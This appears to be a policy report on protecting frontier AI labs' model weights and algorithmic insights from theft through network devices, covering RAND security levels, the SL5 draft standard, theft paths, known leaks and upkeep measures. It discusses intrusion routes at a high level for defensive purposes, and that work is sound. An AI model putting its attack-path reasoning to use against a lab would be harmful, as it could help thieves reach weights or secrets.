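In 2024 RAND wrote that no one could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025, is trying to make SL5 achievable. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, its participants include decision-makers from AI labs, data-centre operators, chip suppliers and national security leaders. Thiergart leads it with Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive. In May 2025 Thiergart said the group had about 40 people and wanted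 American labs to have the option of SL5 within three years.

By March 2026 the Task Force had a technical group of 100 people and a target of 2028 or 2029. That month Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published *SL5 Standard for AI Security* as a preliminary draft, version 0.1. The Task Force wants labs to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, but does not expect them to work at that level now. Switching that quickly is possible only if labs have already done the slow work, so the draft concentrates on measures that take years, such as secure buildings, AI chips with new protective features and a system for vetting staff.

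The SL5 Task Force (2026) thanks OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer in the draft's acknowledgements. This shows that the labs are taking part, but not that they endorse the whole draft or have promised to implement it. The task force updated the draft on June 4 and kept the version number at 0.1.

The draft is an "overlay" on SP 800-53, the US government's main catalogue of security controls. It reproduces selected controls and adds requirements for SL5. The catalogue's control for unsupported components, SA-22, requires an organisation to replace them when the manufacturer's support ends or to arrange support from another source. Thiergart and colleagues do not include SA-22. The draft's closest advice is that a lab should keep the source code and build tools for custom-built components so that it can continue to maintain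 them.

The omission is probably harmless in the long run. The draft covers only measures with long lead times, and replacing a firewall takes only weeks or months. For most other controls, the draft relies on existing high-security baselines. The complete version is to build on the Defense Department's Impact Level 6, which incorporates the FedRAMP High baseline, and that baseline includes SA-22. But the Task Force has not yet specified how these rules map to SL5. Until it does, a lab working from the draft alone would have no rule on when to retire old switches, though it would have detailed requirements for the chips that hold its weights.

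### What labs say and what outsiders can observe

The labs' published policies show which attackers they are preparing for. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework use RAND's scale directly. They recommend security roughly equal to SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate that research. These recommendations are tied to future capabilities and don't show what level Google has reached.

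When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections in May 2025, it said its defences were meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders, which corresponds to most of OC3. It excluded sophisticated insiders and state programmes that specifically target the company. In August 2025 xAI, now part of SpaceX, wrote that its security was enough to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical model information, which is also about OC3. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lists kinds of security controls for highly capable models but does not assign them a RAND level.

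None of the companies claims in these statements to be protected against OC4, the class that probably includes the known campaigns against network devices. The companies may have improved their security since, and a lab has good reason not to publish the exact limits of its defences. But the people who made these statements are responsible for the security they describe, and outsiders cannot check their claims.

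Outside estimates are lower. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by Kokotajlo and colleagues in April 2025, puts its fictional leading lab at SL2 in early 2026, still working towards SL3. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels. Neither is a measurement. Thiergart's remark that some researchers still had weights on their laptops in 2025 is more specific, because a lab where that was true did not meet the SL2 benchmark, however good its other defences were.

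Anthropic and OpenAI both hold common certificates such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, for which independent auditors check a company's security controls or how it manages them. These certificates don't show which class of attacker the controls would stop. No public audit appears to assign any frontier lab a RAND level or report how many of its network devices are unsupported or unpatched.

There is somewhat better evidence for rented computing. In November 2025, SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches chips and data centres, rated 84 AI clouds in the second edition of its ClusterMAX ratings, partly by testing the clusters itself. Security was one of ten criteria. Only CoreWeave, one of OpenAI's suppliers, received the top rating. SemiAnalysis has marked down smaller providers for lacking even a SOC 2 or ISO 27001 certificate. The ratings also reflect speed, price and reliability, so a good one is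 not evidence that a provider meets SL3. But they show that quality varies widely, and that a lab renting extra capacity from a small operator can't assume the operator takes basic precautions.

According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, existing standards remain sound for ordinary data-centre equipment but do not define assets such as weights and checkpoints. In the networks that connect AI chips, the points where conventional standards call for inspecting traffic or enforcing rules "simply don't exist". An auditor can confirm that a lab monitors its office firewall but has no equivalent test for the switches in these back-end networks.

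### Levels and checklists

A common criticism of security frameworks is that organisations end up pursuing certification instead of security. RAND acknowledged this risk in its own framework, warning that overly prescriptive guidance can draw attention away from an organisation's particular needs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that their benchmarks "should not be used as a compliance checklist". In both reports, the measures are meant for rough calibration, and a lab may reach the same protection by other means.

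A lab can satisfy a security checklist and still have compromised network devices. It could meet the SL3 patching deadline with an intruder on its gateway, like the agency that had Firestarter on its patched firewall. The deadline measures how fast the lab updates, not whether anyone got in beforehand.

RAND states explicitly that strong software defences do not make up for weak physical security, and that one forgotten copy of the weights can defeat an otherwise excellent system. A lab's security level therefore shouldn't be read as an average of its defences, although levels encourage this because they look like scores. A lab that has taken 95% of the SL4 measures may be almost as easy to steal from as one that has taken half of them, if the missing 5% includes the measures protecting the device the attacker tries.

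Governments and customers need a common scale to tell whether a lab's "strong security" means protection from a teenager or from an intelligence service. Security levels provide one, even if the requirements listed under each level are imperfect. Recent general frameworks instead let each organisation define its own requirements, and RAND argues that organisations then reach wildly different ideas of what it takes to stop a given attacker. That is tolerable when a company risks only its own money, but the theft of a dangerous model would harm other people too.

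Even so, pressure to turn the levels into formal standards is growing. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes a standard in phases, starting with current best practice and ending with protection against sophisticated states. Governments could then use it in procurement and export rules, and companies could use it to reassure investors and insurers. In July, NIST (2026), the US standards institute, posted an agenda for a workshop on AI data centres that lists a talk on a "RAND SL3 Standard", Thiergart's talk on SL5 and one on a government framework. Four days later, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) released *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft study of threats and security gaps in AI infrastructure, for public comment.

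Once a contract or an export licence depends on a security level, companies will have a strong incentive to reach it as cheaply as possible, and it will matter a great deal who checks compliance. The SL5 draft lets a lab's own chief security officer or site security manager certify that its secure facilities meet the requirements. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this self-certification provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

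## Whether a compromised device leads to stolen weights or algorithms

An intruder who takes over a lab's firewall still has to find the weights or the insights and get them out. The argument that network equipment is a weak link therefore depends on more than the security of the equipment. Written out in full, it has five premises:

1. AI labs depend on network devices that are old, unpatched, badly configured or untrusted.
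2. Capable attackers can take over such devices.
3. Control of a device helps them reach the weights or the insights.
4. They can then take the asset out without anyone noticing.
5. This is easier than the other ways of getting the same thing.

Theft through a network device is possible if every premise except the last is true. The device is a weak link only if the last premise is also true, because a thief with an easier option will probably use that instead.

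### Do labs depend on old equipment?

No frontier lab publishes the age or patch status of the network devices it depends on. Leading labs mostly train their models in data centres built in the past few years, where hardly any switch is old enough to have lost support, although a new switch can still be unpatched or badly configured.

The usual reply is that a lab also relies on offices, rented sites, carriers and companies it has bought, though the evidence is much better for some of these than for others.

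The best evidence is about carriers. Salt Typhoon entered their routers through flaws that already had patches, one of them from 2018, and labs that move data between sites often use carriers' lines.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing, and a tenant often can't inspect the provider's switches. This suggests that the labs have limited control over the equipment, but not that the equipment is old. Many rented AI sites are as new as anything a lab would build for itself.

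The evidence on offices is indirect, mainly NTT's 2019 finding that technology companies had a high share of ageing and obsolete devices. The evidence on employees' homes is slightly better. The KV Botnet that Volt Typhoon used consisted mostly of unsupported home and office routers, and AI researchers presumably buy the same routers as everyone else.

The point about acquisitions is mostly inference. A company that buys another takes over its firewalls, along with any intruder already inside. Marriott bought the hotel group Starwood in 2016 and found two years later that intruders had been in Starwood's reservation system since 2014. However, that case involved a database of hotel guests and does not show how AI labs treat the companies they buy.

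A lab could largely remove this premise for its own offices by keeping a complete inventory of devices and retiring each one before its support ends. This is harder to do for employees' homes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would let staff work remotely only from approved fixed locations at ISL4, and would ban remote work on insights at ISL5.

### Can attackers take the devices over?

This is the best-supported premise. State hackers have taken over carriers' routers, a federal agency's firewall and large numbers of home routers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that attackers of every class commonly get in through unpatched flaws, which they describe as one of the most common entry points. They add that research environments are especially exposed because developers may work from home or on personal devices, and because teams often prioritize working software and easy collaboration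 over quick patching.

Promptly patching and retiring devices would close the cheapest ways in, but it would not keep out a state willing to use a zero-day. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite market prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million per zero-day, so an OC4 operation with a $10 million budget could buy four of the most expensive. Zero-days can also last a long time. Earlier RAND research found an average of 6.9 years between an exploit developer discovering a flaw and someone else publicly disclosing it.

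A state that uses a zero-day risks losing it, since the victim may discover the flaw and the manufacturer may then fix it for everyone. Patching therefore helps even against states, because it forces them to risk a valuable zero-day, but it helps much more against criminals.

### From the device to the weights

A lab that meets the SL2 benchmark keeps its weights only on servers, normally in a data centre. To reach them, an intruder on the office firewall needs a connection from the office to the data centre and has to pass as a legitimate user of the storage system. The files may also be encrypted. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a real campaign will typically chain several of the individual techniques on their list of attack vectors.

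If four barriers remain and each independently has a 50% chance of stopping the intruder, the intruder gets past all four about 6% of the time. On real networks, the barriers often aren't independent. If one administrator's account opens all four, an intruder who has a 50% chance of stealing that account has the same chance of reaching the weights.

Volt Typhoon captured a domain administrator's account from a firewall, so a single compromised device can give an attacker that level of access. An old office firewall probably endangers weights mainly by letting attackers steal an administrator's login that is stored on it or passes through it.

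The most direct defence is to combine segmentation with storage that checks the identity behind every request, wherever on the network it comes from. An intruder who had compromised the firewall would then gain little from being on the office network. The lab also has to keep administrator accounts for the weight store separate from those for the office.

Some devices are much closer to the weights than an office firewall. A switch on the data centre's management network may give access to the controllers that can reconfigure servers, which could let an intruder avoid several barriers at once. Such a switch is harder to reach from outside, so an attacker would normally first need another foothold or help from someone at the site. An intruder could also avoid the barriers around the main copy of the weights if an engineer has left a checkpoint on a test server outside the protected network.

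There is little public evidence that a compromised network device leads to stolen weights. In the known campaigns, intruders used network devices to take call records, passwords, configurations and encryption keys, and to move between networks. Those are early steps in stealing weights, but none of the campaigns is a public example of the later steps.

### From the device to the insights

Algorithmic insights are usually easier to reach from a compromised device than weights are. Researchers need code, experiment notes and chat every day, so a lab has to make them available to ordinary staff accounts. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that one stolen set of credentials may give access to several collections of this material. An intruder may not need the main copy of an insight, because people also describe their work in email attachments, drafts of conference talks and grant applications.

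How much the office firewall matters depends on where the lab keeps its code, chat and documents. Many companies use outside services for these, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name Slack, GitHub and Notion among the vendors whose products handle insights. An employee's connection to these services is encrypted as it passes through the office firewall. Someone who controls the firewall can see that a researcher is using GitHub, but not which file is open.

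At a lab that works this way, an intruder might get very little from the firewall alone, but they would get far more at a lab that runs its own document server and trusts every machine on the office network. Whether an old office firewall is a serious threat to insights depends largely on this difference, and outsiders don't know which description fits each lab.

The risk is greater if the firewall is also a VPN gateway, because employees' logins and decrypted traffic pass through it. A home router carries work traffic that the employer's software has normally encrypted, so an intruder can read little of it. The router is probably most useful to an attacker as a relay, because its address looks familiar to the lab. Certificates on employees' laptops are a good defence against that.

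Carriers present a different problem because people still explain things by phone. The privacy of an ordinary call or text message depends on the carriers that handle it, and Salt Typhoon targeted politicians' phones through carriers. The RAND workshop's example of a major idea leaking through an overheard call is therefore realistic. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would, from ISL2 onwards, prohibit staff from sending sensitive insights over insecure channels. This rule is cheap and requires no change to the carrier's equipment.

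Call records could also help a thief indirectly. A state that knows whom a researcher talks to and where they go has a better idea of whom to approach and how. It would still have to get the algorithmic insight from a person rather than from the compromised router.

The most general defence for insights is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person access only to the work they need. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call it the central principle of insight security. At ISL2 it is an informal habit of sharing sensitive research only with the relevant teams. At ISL3 the access system enforces the boundaries, and at ISL4 encryption separates the compartments. An intruder with one researcher's account would then get one team's work instead of the whole lab's.

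Compartments reduce productivity because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. The experts agreed that high security is expensive but disagreed about whether it is worth the lost productivity in a given organisation.

### Getting the asset out

The difference in size between weights and algorithms matters most at this stage. Two thousand pages of plain text take up roughly six megabytes, about the size of a couple of phone photos. A terabyte of weights is more than 150,000 times as large.

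A cap on outgoing data can therefore slow a theft of weights enough for somebody to notice and stop it. An interrupted theft may also be worth little, since a model with much of its weight file missing generally won't work. However, the cap has to be on a device that the intruder doesn't control. The agencies that investigated Salt Typhoon expected large-scale theft from any established break-in, so an intruder on a badly monitored router can move a lot of data. Large transfers are also easier to hide on a carrier's router, which handles enormous amounts of traffic, than on a closely watched link from a weight store.

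No practical cap would stop six megabytes of text, because the lab's staff send far more than that every hour. ISL3 includes data-loss prevention, software that looks for sensitive material leaving the network. It may recognise a labelled document, but probably not a three-line idea that the thief has reworded. At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add "canary traps", false details that the lab plants so that a leaked copy can be traced to its source. These can reveal a theft only after the information has left the network.

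A lab may therefore still be able to stop the theft of its weights after an intruder reaches them, but it has to prevent the intruder from reading its algorithmic insights at all. Even quick detection may come too late to protect those insights, and Firestarter went undetected on the federal agency's firewall for months.

### Three places at an invented lab

A hypothetical lab has 300 employees and an office firewall that lost support two years ago. It trains models in a rented data centre, where the landlord runs new, supported switches. A carrier's line joins the two sites. Outside services host the lab's code and chat, but researchers keep their experiment notes on a server in the office.

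**The office.** The notes are the most exposed asset here, because the server accepts connections from any machine on the office network. The weights are in the data centre, which accepts connections only from people who have a physical security key and a lab-issued laptop with the right certificate. That requirement still protects the weights if an intruder takes over the firewall. If the engineers had configured the data centre to trust every connection from the office, the security of the weights would depend on a firewall that no longer receives patches.

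Replacing the firewall would remove its unpatched flaws. Making the notes server check each user would protect the notes even if the new firewall also failed, and the lab could probably make that change sooner.

**The data centre.** Both the weights and the algorithms are at risk here, because the machines hold the weights and run the training code. An audit for unsupported devices would find nothing wrong. But the landlord administers the switches and the management network, so the lab cannot check for itself whether someone has broken into them.

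The lab can encrypt its stored weights with keys that the landlord doesn't hold. But the machines have to decrypt the weights to run the model, and someone who controls a machine at that moment may be able to copy them unless the chips have special protections. If someone does copy them, the lab depends on limits on outgoing data to stop the theft, and the landlord may control those limits too.

**The carrier link.** Suppose an intruder controls a router that the carrier has neglected. If the lab encrypts everything on its own machines before sending it, the intruder learns when the two sites exchange data and how much. That may reveal that a training run is under way, but not the weights or the method.

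The intruder could record the encrypted traffic and hope to read it years later with a quantum computer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' ISL4 includes encryption designed to resist this. They note that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks, while others may stay valuable for years, so only part of the recorded traffic would still be worth reading.

The protection on the link can also fail at the office end. If the old firewall encrypts the traffic, an intruder on the firewall can read it before encryption, whether or not the carrier's routers are compromised.

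This lab's oldest device mainly puts the lab's notes at risk. The weights are at a site with no old equipment, where their safety depends on the contract and on how well the landlord runs the network.

### Are other routes easier?

The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted consistently treated human intelligence as the highest-priority threat to insights. The term covers bribery, extortion, seduction, planting a candidate in a job, approaching former employees, and drawing information out of someone in a seemingly innocent conversation. Many of the experts' concerns were about loyal employees saying too much at a conference or a party.

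Only three of the 20 participants had expertise in human-intelligence attacks, so the result doesn't just reflect specialists promoting their own subject. But the list of participants' fields has no separate entry for telecommunications or network equipment, although the four security engineers presumably knew the subject well. The workshop took place in May 2025, before the 13-country advisory on Salt Typhoon and before Cisco disclosed the attacks on its firewalls, so the participants might rate network devices a little higher today.

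The ranking also doesn't give network devices a single score. RAND's 2026 list has a vector called "attack of network components", but it means attacks by radio or other electromagnetic signals from some distance away. The examples that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give are flaws in Advantech's wireless access points and Broadcom's Wi-Fi chips, which someone within radio range could have exploited. A break-in over the internet to an unpatched router belongs under a different heading, and so do most of the other attacks that matter here:

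| Event | Where it fits in RAND's 2026 list |
|---|---|
| Break-in over the internet to an unpatched or unsupported router | Vulnerabilities for which a patch exists |
| Use of an unknown flaw in a VPN gateway | Individual zero-days |
| Login to a router with a password that someone left exposed | Exposed credentials |
| Access through a badly configured firewall | Incorrect configuration |
| Tampering with a switch before delivery | Services and equipment the organisation uses |
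| Tapping a carrier's cable | Eavesdropping and wiretaps |
| Radio attack on an office wireless access point | Attack of network components |

The first row includes unsupported routers, because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explicitly count products that no longer receive patches. The fit is awkward, since the owners of these routers often have no patch to install.

These headings also cover laptops, servers and cloud services, so the experts' scores don't show whether a neglected firewall is easier to exploit than a talkative employee. But the experts rated exposed credentials and misconfiguration as feasible even for the least capable attackers, so some routes through network devices may be about as easy as some routes through people.

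A state might also choose to attack a network device even when recruiting an employee looks easier. The employee may report the approach, and an agent who makes it in person can be arrested. Hackers can work from their own country and may collect new material through a compromised gateway for months, whereas a conversation reveals only what one person knows. The choice depends on what the state wants and how much it would mind being caught.

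### How AI secrets have been lost

Publicly known losses give some indication of which routes work in practice, and in the best-documented case the thief already had access. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes how Linwei Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information from Google's network to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. During that time, Ding was in discussions to become chief technology officer of one Chinese company and was founding another.

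The documents described Google's AI chips, the software that makes thousands of them work together as a supercomputer, and a network card that Google had designed for fast communication inside those machines. Much of this was know-how for building and running clusters, so it only partly overlaps with RAND's definition of algorithmic insights. The documents did not include a model's weights.

Ding did not need to break into anything, so a newer firewall would not have stopped him. Closer monitoring might have caught his uploads, since they continued for about 11 months.

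The case is weaker evidence about state espionage than the press release's headline suggests. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), the judge threw out the espionage counts in August, finding too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, but let the trade-secret convictions stand. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reported a sentence of one year minus a day. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned Ding's business network, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports.

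The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), which reprints a New York Times investigation, reports that an outside hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The hacker took details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work, but did not get into the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI. This is what we would expect if insights are easier to reach than weights, though it is only one case.

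The New York Times did not explain how the hacker got in. The hacker could have used a compromised network device, a stolen password, or a flaw in the messaging software. OpenAI's executives thought the hacker was acting privately, and they knew of no link to a foreign government. If they were right, taking this material did not require a state's resources.

The executives told employees in April 2023 but not the public or the FBI. The public learned of the intrusion more than a year later, from two people who spoke anonymously. Other labs may have had similar losses that never became known.

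The largest known campaign required no access to a lab's internal network. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued an advisory about distillation, which Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies* describes as training a less capable model on the outputs of a larger one. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (small pieces of text that models process) from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

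The companies spread millions of requests over different accounts and platforms, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The advisory lists which models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests, The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports. Because the companies queried the models as paying customers do, replacing every router in the lab would make no difference. The defence is to detect and block suspicious accounts.

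Distillation doesn't give the copier the original weights or a description of how the lab trained them, but it can transfer some of the model's abilities, which may be enough for a competitor. A model's answers can also sometimes reveal part of the model directly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite researchers who recovered one component of OpenAI models through ordinary access, though experts disagree widely about how much such methods could extract.

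None of these losses is known to have involved a compromised network device. Ding and the distillers used other routes, and the OpenAI hacker's route is unknown. Three cases are too few to show that attackers avoid network equipment, especially since theft through a router may be among the hardest to discover. But they show that people have obtained valuable AI secrets without compromising it, and they fit the experts' view that a lab's own staff and systems are easier to exploit.

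That weakens the claim that network devices are the weak link today, but they could account for a larger share of the risk as labs close the other routes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a state has a 30% chance each year of obtaining a certain insight through people and an independent 10% chance of obtaining it through a network device. Its overall chance is 37%. Making every device perfectly secure would lower that to 30%, removing about a fifth of the risk. If the lab had already cut the chance of a leak through people to 5%, the overall chance would be 14.5%, and securing the devices would remove about two-thirds of it.

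## Keeping network devices sound

Most official advice on network devices is about routine upkeep. Owners should know which devices they have, replace and patch them on time, restrict who can change their settings and check for tampering. CISA's *Enhanced visibility and hardening guidance* gives detailed instructions based on a campaign in which Chinese state hackers broke into telecommunications carriers. CISA published it in December 2024 with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada and New Zealand. The agencies wrote it for carriers but think it may also suit organisations with business network equipment on their own premises, such as AI labs with office networks.

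The agencies reported that the break-ins they had identified matched existing weaknesses in the victims' equipment, and that they had seen nothing new. This is good reason to think upkeep prevents intrusions, but it doesn't show how many. There appears to be no public study comparing similar organisations that do and don't follow the advice.

### Inventory and replacement

An inventory records each device's model, serial number, firmware version, location and end-of-support date. Without one, an old firewall can stay connected because everyone has forgotten it. CISA and its partners also tell owners to scan their networks for undocumented devices. A scan misses equipment that is switched off or on a network the scanner can't reach, so a careful owner also checks purchase records and walks through the equipment rooms.

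An inventory mainly takes staff time, because the list goes out of date whenever an engineer moves something. When someone announces a flaw, the owner can look up the affected devices instead of spending days searching for them, though the inventory doesn't block attacks itself. It also helps the owner get the fix. After Firestarter, Cisco offered free upgrades even to customers without a service contract, but asked them to have the serial number ready.

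If an owner replaces a device before its support ends, they can keep getting patches for newly found flaws. The price of the device is only part of the cost. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Shifts Federal Cyber Security Landscape with Sweeping Mandate*, agencies with a lot of old technology will have to replace entire systems, because they also own software built to work with the old devices. A young AI lab probably has less software of this kind.

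Suppose a lab has 400 network devices that cost $10,000 each on average. Replacing them every four years instead of every eight raises the annual cost from $500,000 to $1 million. Either sum is tiny compared with the cost of a large training cluster. The lab may find it harder to spare engineers to test the new devices and to schedule the outages than to find the money.

### Patching exploited flaws first

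Few organisations can patch everything quickly. *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a guide by Tenable, which sells software for finding flaws, cites Verizon's finding that organisations fully fixed only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% the year before. Those figures cover all kinds of software, not just network devices.

Setting priorities makes the work more manageable. When CISA tested its new timetable at one large agency, about 1% of cases had a three-day deadline and more than 60% could wait for the next major upgrade. CISA also publishes the answers to three of its four questions about each flaw, so the owner only has to work out whether outsiders can reach the device. According to Tenable, even an internal device has a three-day deadline if attackers already use the flaw and it gives them total control. A management switch inside a data centre can therefore be as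 urgent to fix as a VPN gateway.

Urgent patches still come often, and sometimes at bad times:

- In October 2025, cloud companies had to respond to an emergency order on devices from F5, which makes load balancers, as FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025) explains.
- In March, CISA (2026) added new duties to an order on Cisco systems that manage the links between an organisation's sites.
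- Poireault (2026), in *CISA Mandates Urgent Patch for Actively Exploited Fortinet Flaws*, reported on a Friday in July that agencies had until Sunday to patch two critical flaws.
- Jones (2026), in *CISA calls on Citrix NetScaler customers to patch as new flaws disclosed*, wrote in October that a new critical flaw was adding to the workload of customers still dealing with other recent ones.

Another drawback of buying from all these companies is that a lab needs someone on call every weekend who knows each product.

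Official advice differs on whether to test patches first. The February 2026 fact sheet recommends automatic updates on all devices, while the 2024 guidance advises engineers to test patches before installing them. Automatic updates make sense for home routers, where a failed update disconnects one household. In a data centre, a lab can install important devices in pairs and update one while the other carries the traffic. This avoids most of the downtime, but the lab has to buy twice as many of those devices.

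Patching can't stop a zero-day. Line Viper, one of the tools attackers used on Cisco firewalls, targeted firmware versions that were fully patched at the time of the NCSC's analysis. CISA also warns that a patch "generally does not evict a threat actor", according to Elastio's *Patching Is Not Remediation. CISA Just Made That Federal Policy*.

### Settings and the management network

Switching off obsolete features, such as management protocols that send passwords unencrypted, removes weaknesses that patches don't fix. The 2024 guidance also recommends turning off unused VPN functions and replacing every default password. These changes cost almost no money, but somebody has to find out which of the lab's tools still depend on the old features, and something usually breaks. Switching off old features also doesn't protect against a flaw in a feature the lab needs.

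A feature that an administrator turns off may not stay off. CISA and its partners therefore advise keeping the approved settings on a central system and sending them to the devices, instead of relying on each device's own copy. They also advise checking each device's settings often and, if possible, overwriting them with the approved ones. Overwriting would undo changes like those intruders made to access rules on carriers' routers. It fails if the intruder controls the central system or has altered the firmware so that the device only appears to follow the approved settings.

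The agencies also want administrators to manage devices over a physically separate network. Devices on this network should not be able to manage one another, so that an intruder on one switch can't use it to reconfigure others. Administrators should connect from computers used only for this work and log in with a strong second factor, such as a physical security key.

The server that checks these logins should have no link to the company's main identity system. Otherwise, someone who steals an office administrator's account may also take over the routers. Accounts stored on the devices are for emergencies, and administrators should change the password after each use.

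All this requires extra switches, cabling, computers and accounts, and can slow repairs during an outage. NVIDIA's reference design shares equipment, so it does not achieve physical separation. The agencies believe a properly built management network can counter many of the attackers' techniques, but they give no figures.

A separate management network would not have prevented the zero-day attacks on Cisco firewalls, because the attackers came in through the VPN service, which has to accept connections from outside. It might have hindered them from moving on to other devices. The management network also becomes a valuable target, since anyone who breaks into it may reach every device at the site.

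### Logs kept elsewhere

Because intruders can erase the logs on a device, the 2024 guidance recommends sending them over an encrypted connection to a central server and keeping further copies off-site. It also recommends recording traffic at the points where it enters and leaves the network, and setting alarms for unusual changes.

Storing logs is fairly cheap, but the lab also needs people who know what normal traffic looks like and have time to investigate alarms. If nobody reads them, the logs are useful only after a break-in, when investigators want to know what the intruder took.

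CISA found Firestarter through network monitoring after patching had failed to remove it, which is the best evidence for monitoring. A lab can do something similar by recording the firewall's traffic on a separate machine.

An intruder who controls a device can stop it from sending logs, but defenders can detect this if they have set an alarm for missing logs. False or incomplete logs are a harder problem. Even in an accurate log, a busy analyst could easily miss the commands that Firestarter's operators disguised as ordinary VPN requests.

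### Verified start-up and firmware checks

A device with verified start-up, which Cisco calls Secure Boot, checks its software in stages as it powers on. A part that an intruder can't easily change checks the manufacturer's digital signature on the first piece of code. That code checks the next piece, and so on until the operating system is running. If a signature is wrong, start-up stops.

An owner can also check the software by hand, by comparing the hash of the device's software with the one the manufacturer publishes. A *hash* is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the hash. CISA and its partners suggest calculating the hash on a trusted computer if the device has no reliable tool for it. Owners may need a maintenance contract to get the manufacturer's hashes.

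Hash checks are cheap and easy to automate, but verified start-up depends on the hardware, so a lab with older devices has to replace them to get it. The Cisco attacks are unusually good evidence that verified start-up is valuable, because the same group used the same flaws against devices with and without it. Investigators found altered start-up code only on models that lacked it, and CISA said Secure Boot on the Firepower models would detect this kind of tampering.

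But Secure Boot didn't stop Firestarter, and neither kind of check is likely to catch code that exists only in the device's memory. Both also accept a backdoor if the manufacturer has signed it, as happened with Juniper's firewalls in 2015.

### Examining a suspect device

A network device's list of running programs comes from its own software, which an intruder may have altered. With a laptop, an investigator can avoid this problem by removing the drive and reading it on another computer. A copy of the network device's memory is better evidence than the list, but few companies employ anyone who can interpret one.

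Help Net Security's *New Cisco firewall malware can only be killed by pulling the plug* describes Firestarter as exceptionally hard to detect without closely examining memory or network traffic. Cisco published a quick test that looks for a telltale program, but warned that the attackers could change the program's name. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that the firewall is clean. Cisco later added instructions for recognising false alarms, because a legitimate program could also produce a positive result.

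In the 2025 order, CISA told agencies to submit copies of the memory from their exposed Cisco firewalls. If the analysis showed a break-in, they had to disconnect the device from the network but leave it switched on to preserve its memory. Organisations outside the government could submit copies too. For a lab with no specialist of its own, this kind of help is probably more useful than another security product. The better long-term solution is for manufacturers to make devices easier to examine, and the NCSC has published guidance for them on this.

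### Cleaning or replacing it

Reimaging a firewall and replacing its passwords and keys, as Cisco advised after Firestarter, should be enough if the device is still supported and the manufacturer is confident that reimaging overwrites every place the implant could be.

Replacing a device is safer than reimaging it if the device is unsupported, if an intruder has altered start-up code that reimaging does not overwrite, or if nobody can tell how far the tampering went. In 2025, CISA ordered agencies to permanently disconnect the oldest Cisco models even if checks had found no sign of compromise.

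The price of a new device often matters little. Suppose a reimaged firewall has a 5% chance of still containing an implant, and a new one costs $20,000. If the new one is certain to be clean, replacement is worthwhile whenever the implant would do more than $400,000 of damage. An implant in a firewall that protects a lab's weights could easily do more damage than that.

### How often to replace healthy devices

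RAND's fourth level for insights, ISL4, would have labs replace critical hardware at fixed intervals even if it is still supported. One objection is that new equipment also brings risks. A new model contains code that fewer people have examined, an attacker could tamper with any delivery, and engineers can make mistakes when they transfer the settings. Firestarter affected many newer Cisco firewalls but none of the old ASA 5500-X models. In the lab with 400 devices, shortening the interval from eight years to four would increase deliveries from 50 a year to 100.

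NTT found the fewest known vulnerabilities in current devices, which weakens the objection about flaws, although researchers had had more time to find flaws in the old ones. Newer devices are also more likely to verify their software at start-up.

Replacing devices at fixed intervals also removes hidden implants, but slowly. If intruders arrive at random times and stay until the device is replaced, a four-year interval gives them two years on average. Reimaging every three months would cut that to about six weeks for any implant that reimaging removes. It would require no hardware deliveries, but it would mean four planned outages a year for each device. An intruder who still has a valid password can return after either measure.

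Replacing every device before its support ends is clearly worthwhile. Replacing devices sooner than that makes sense mainly for the few that protect the weights, where a deeply hidden implant would do the most harm. For those, a lab can buy the replacements early enough to inspect them, and replace one of each pair at a time so that a flaw in the new devices doesn't affect both. It also has to wipe or destroy the old devices, which may still contain passwords and keys.

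### Equipment that a lab rents

A lab that rents its cluster depends on the provider for all these measures. Between April and July 2026, Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt's team at SemiAnalysis tested 32 clusters from 25 companies that rent out AI chips (*Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, 2026). Some providers had left the servers' management networks open to customers. One shared cluster was running software more than two years out of date. On another provider's back-end network, the testers could see 532 machine names and connection points, some belonging to other customers.

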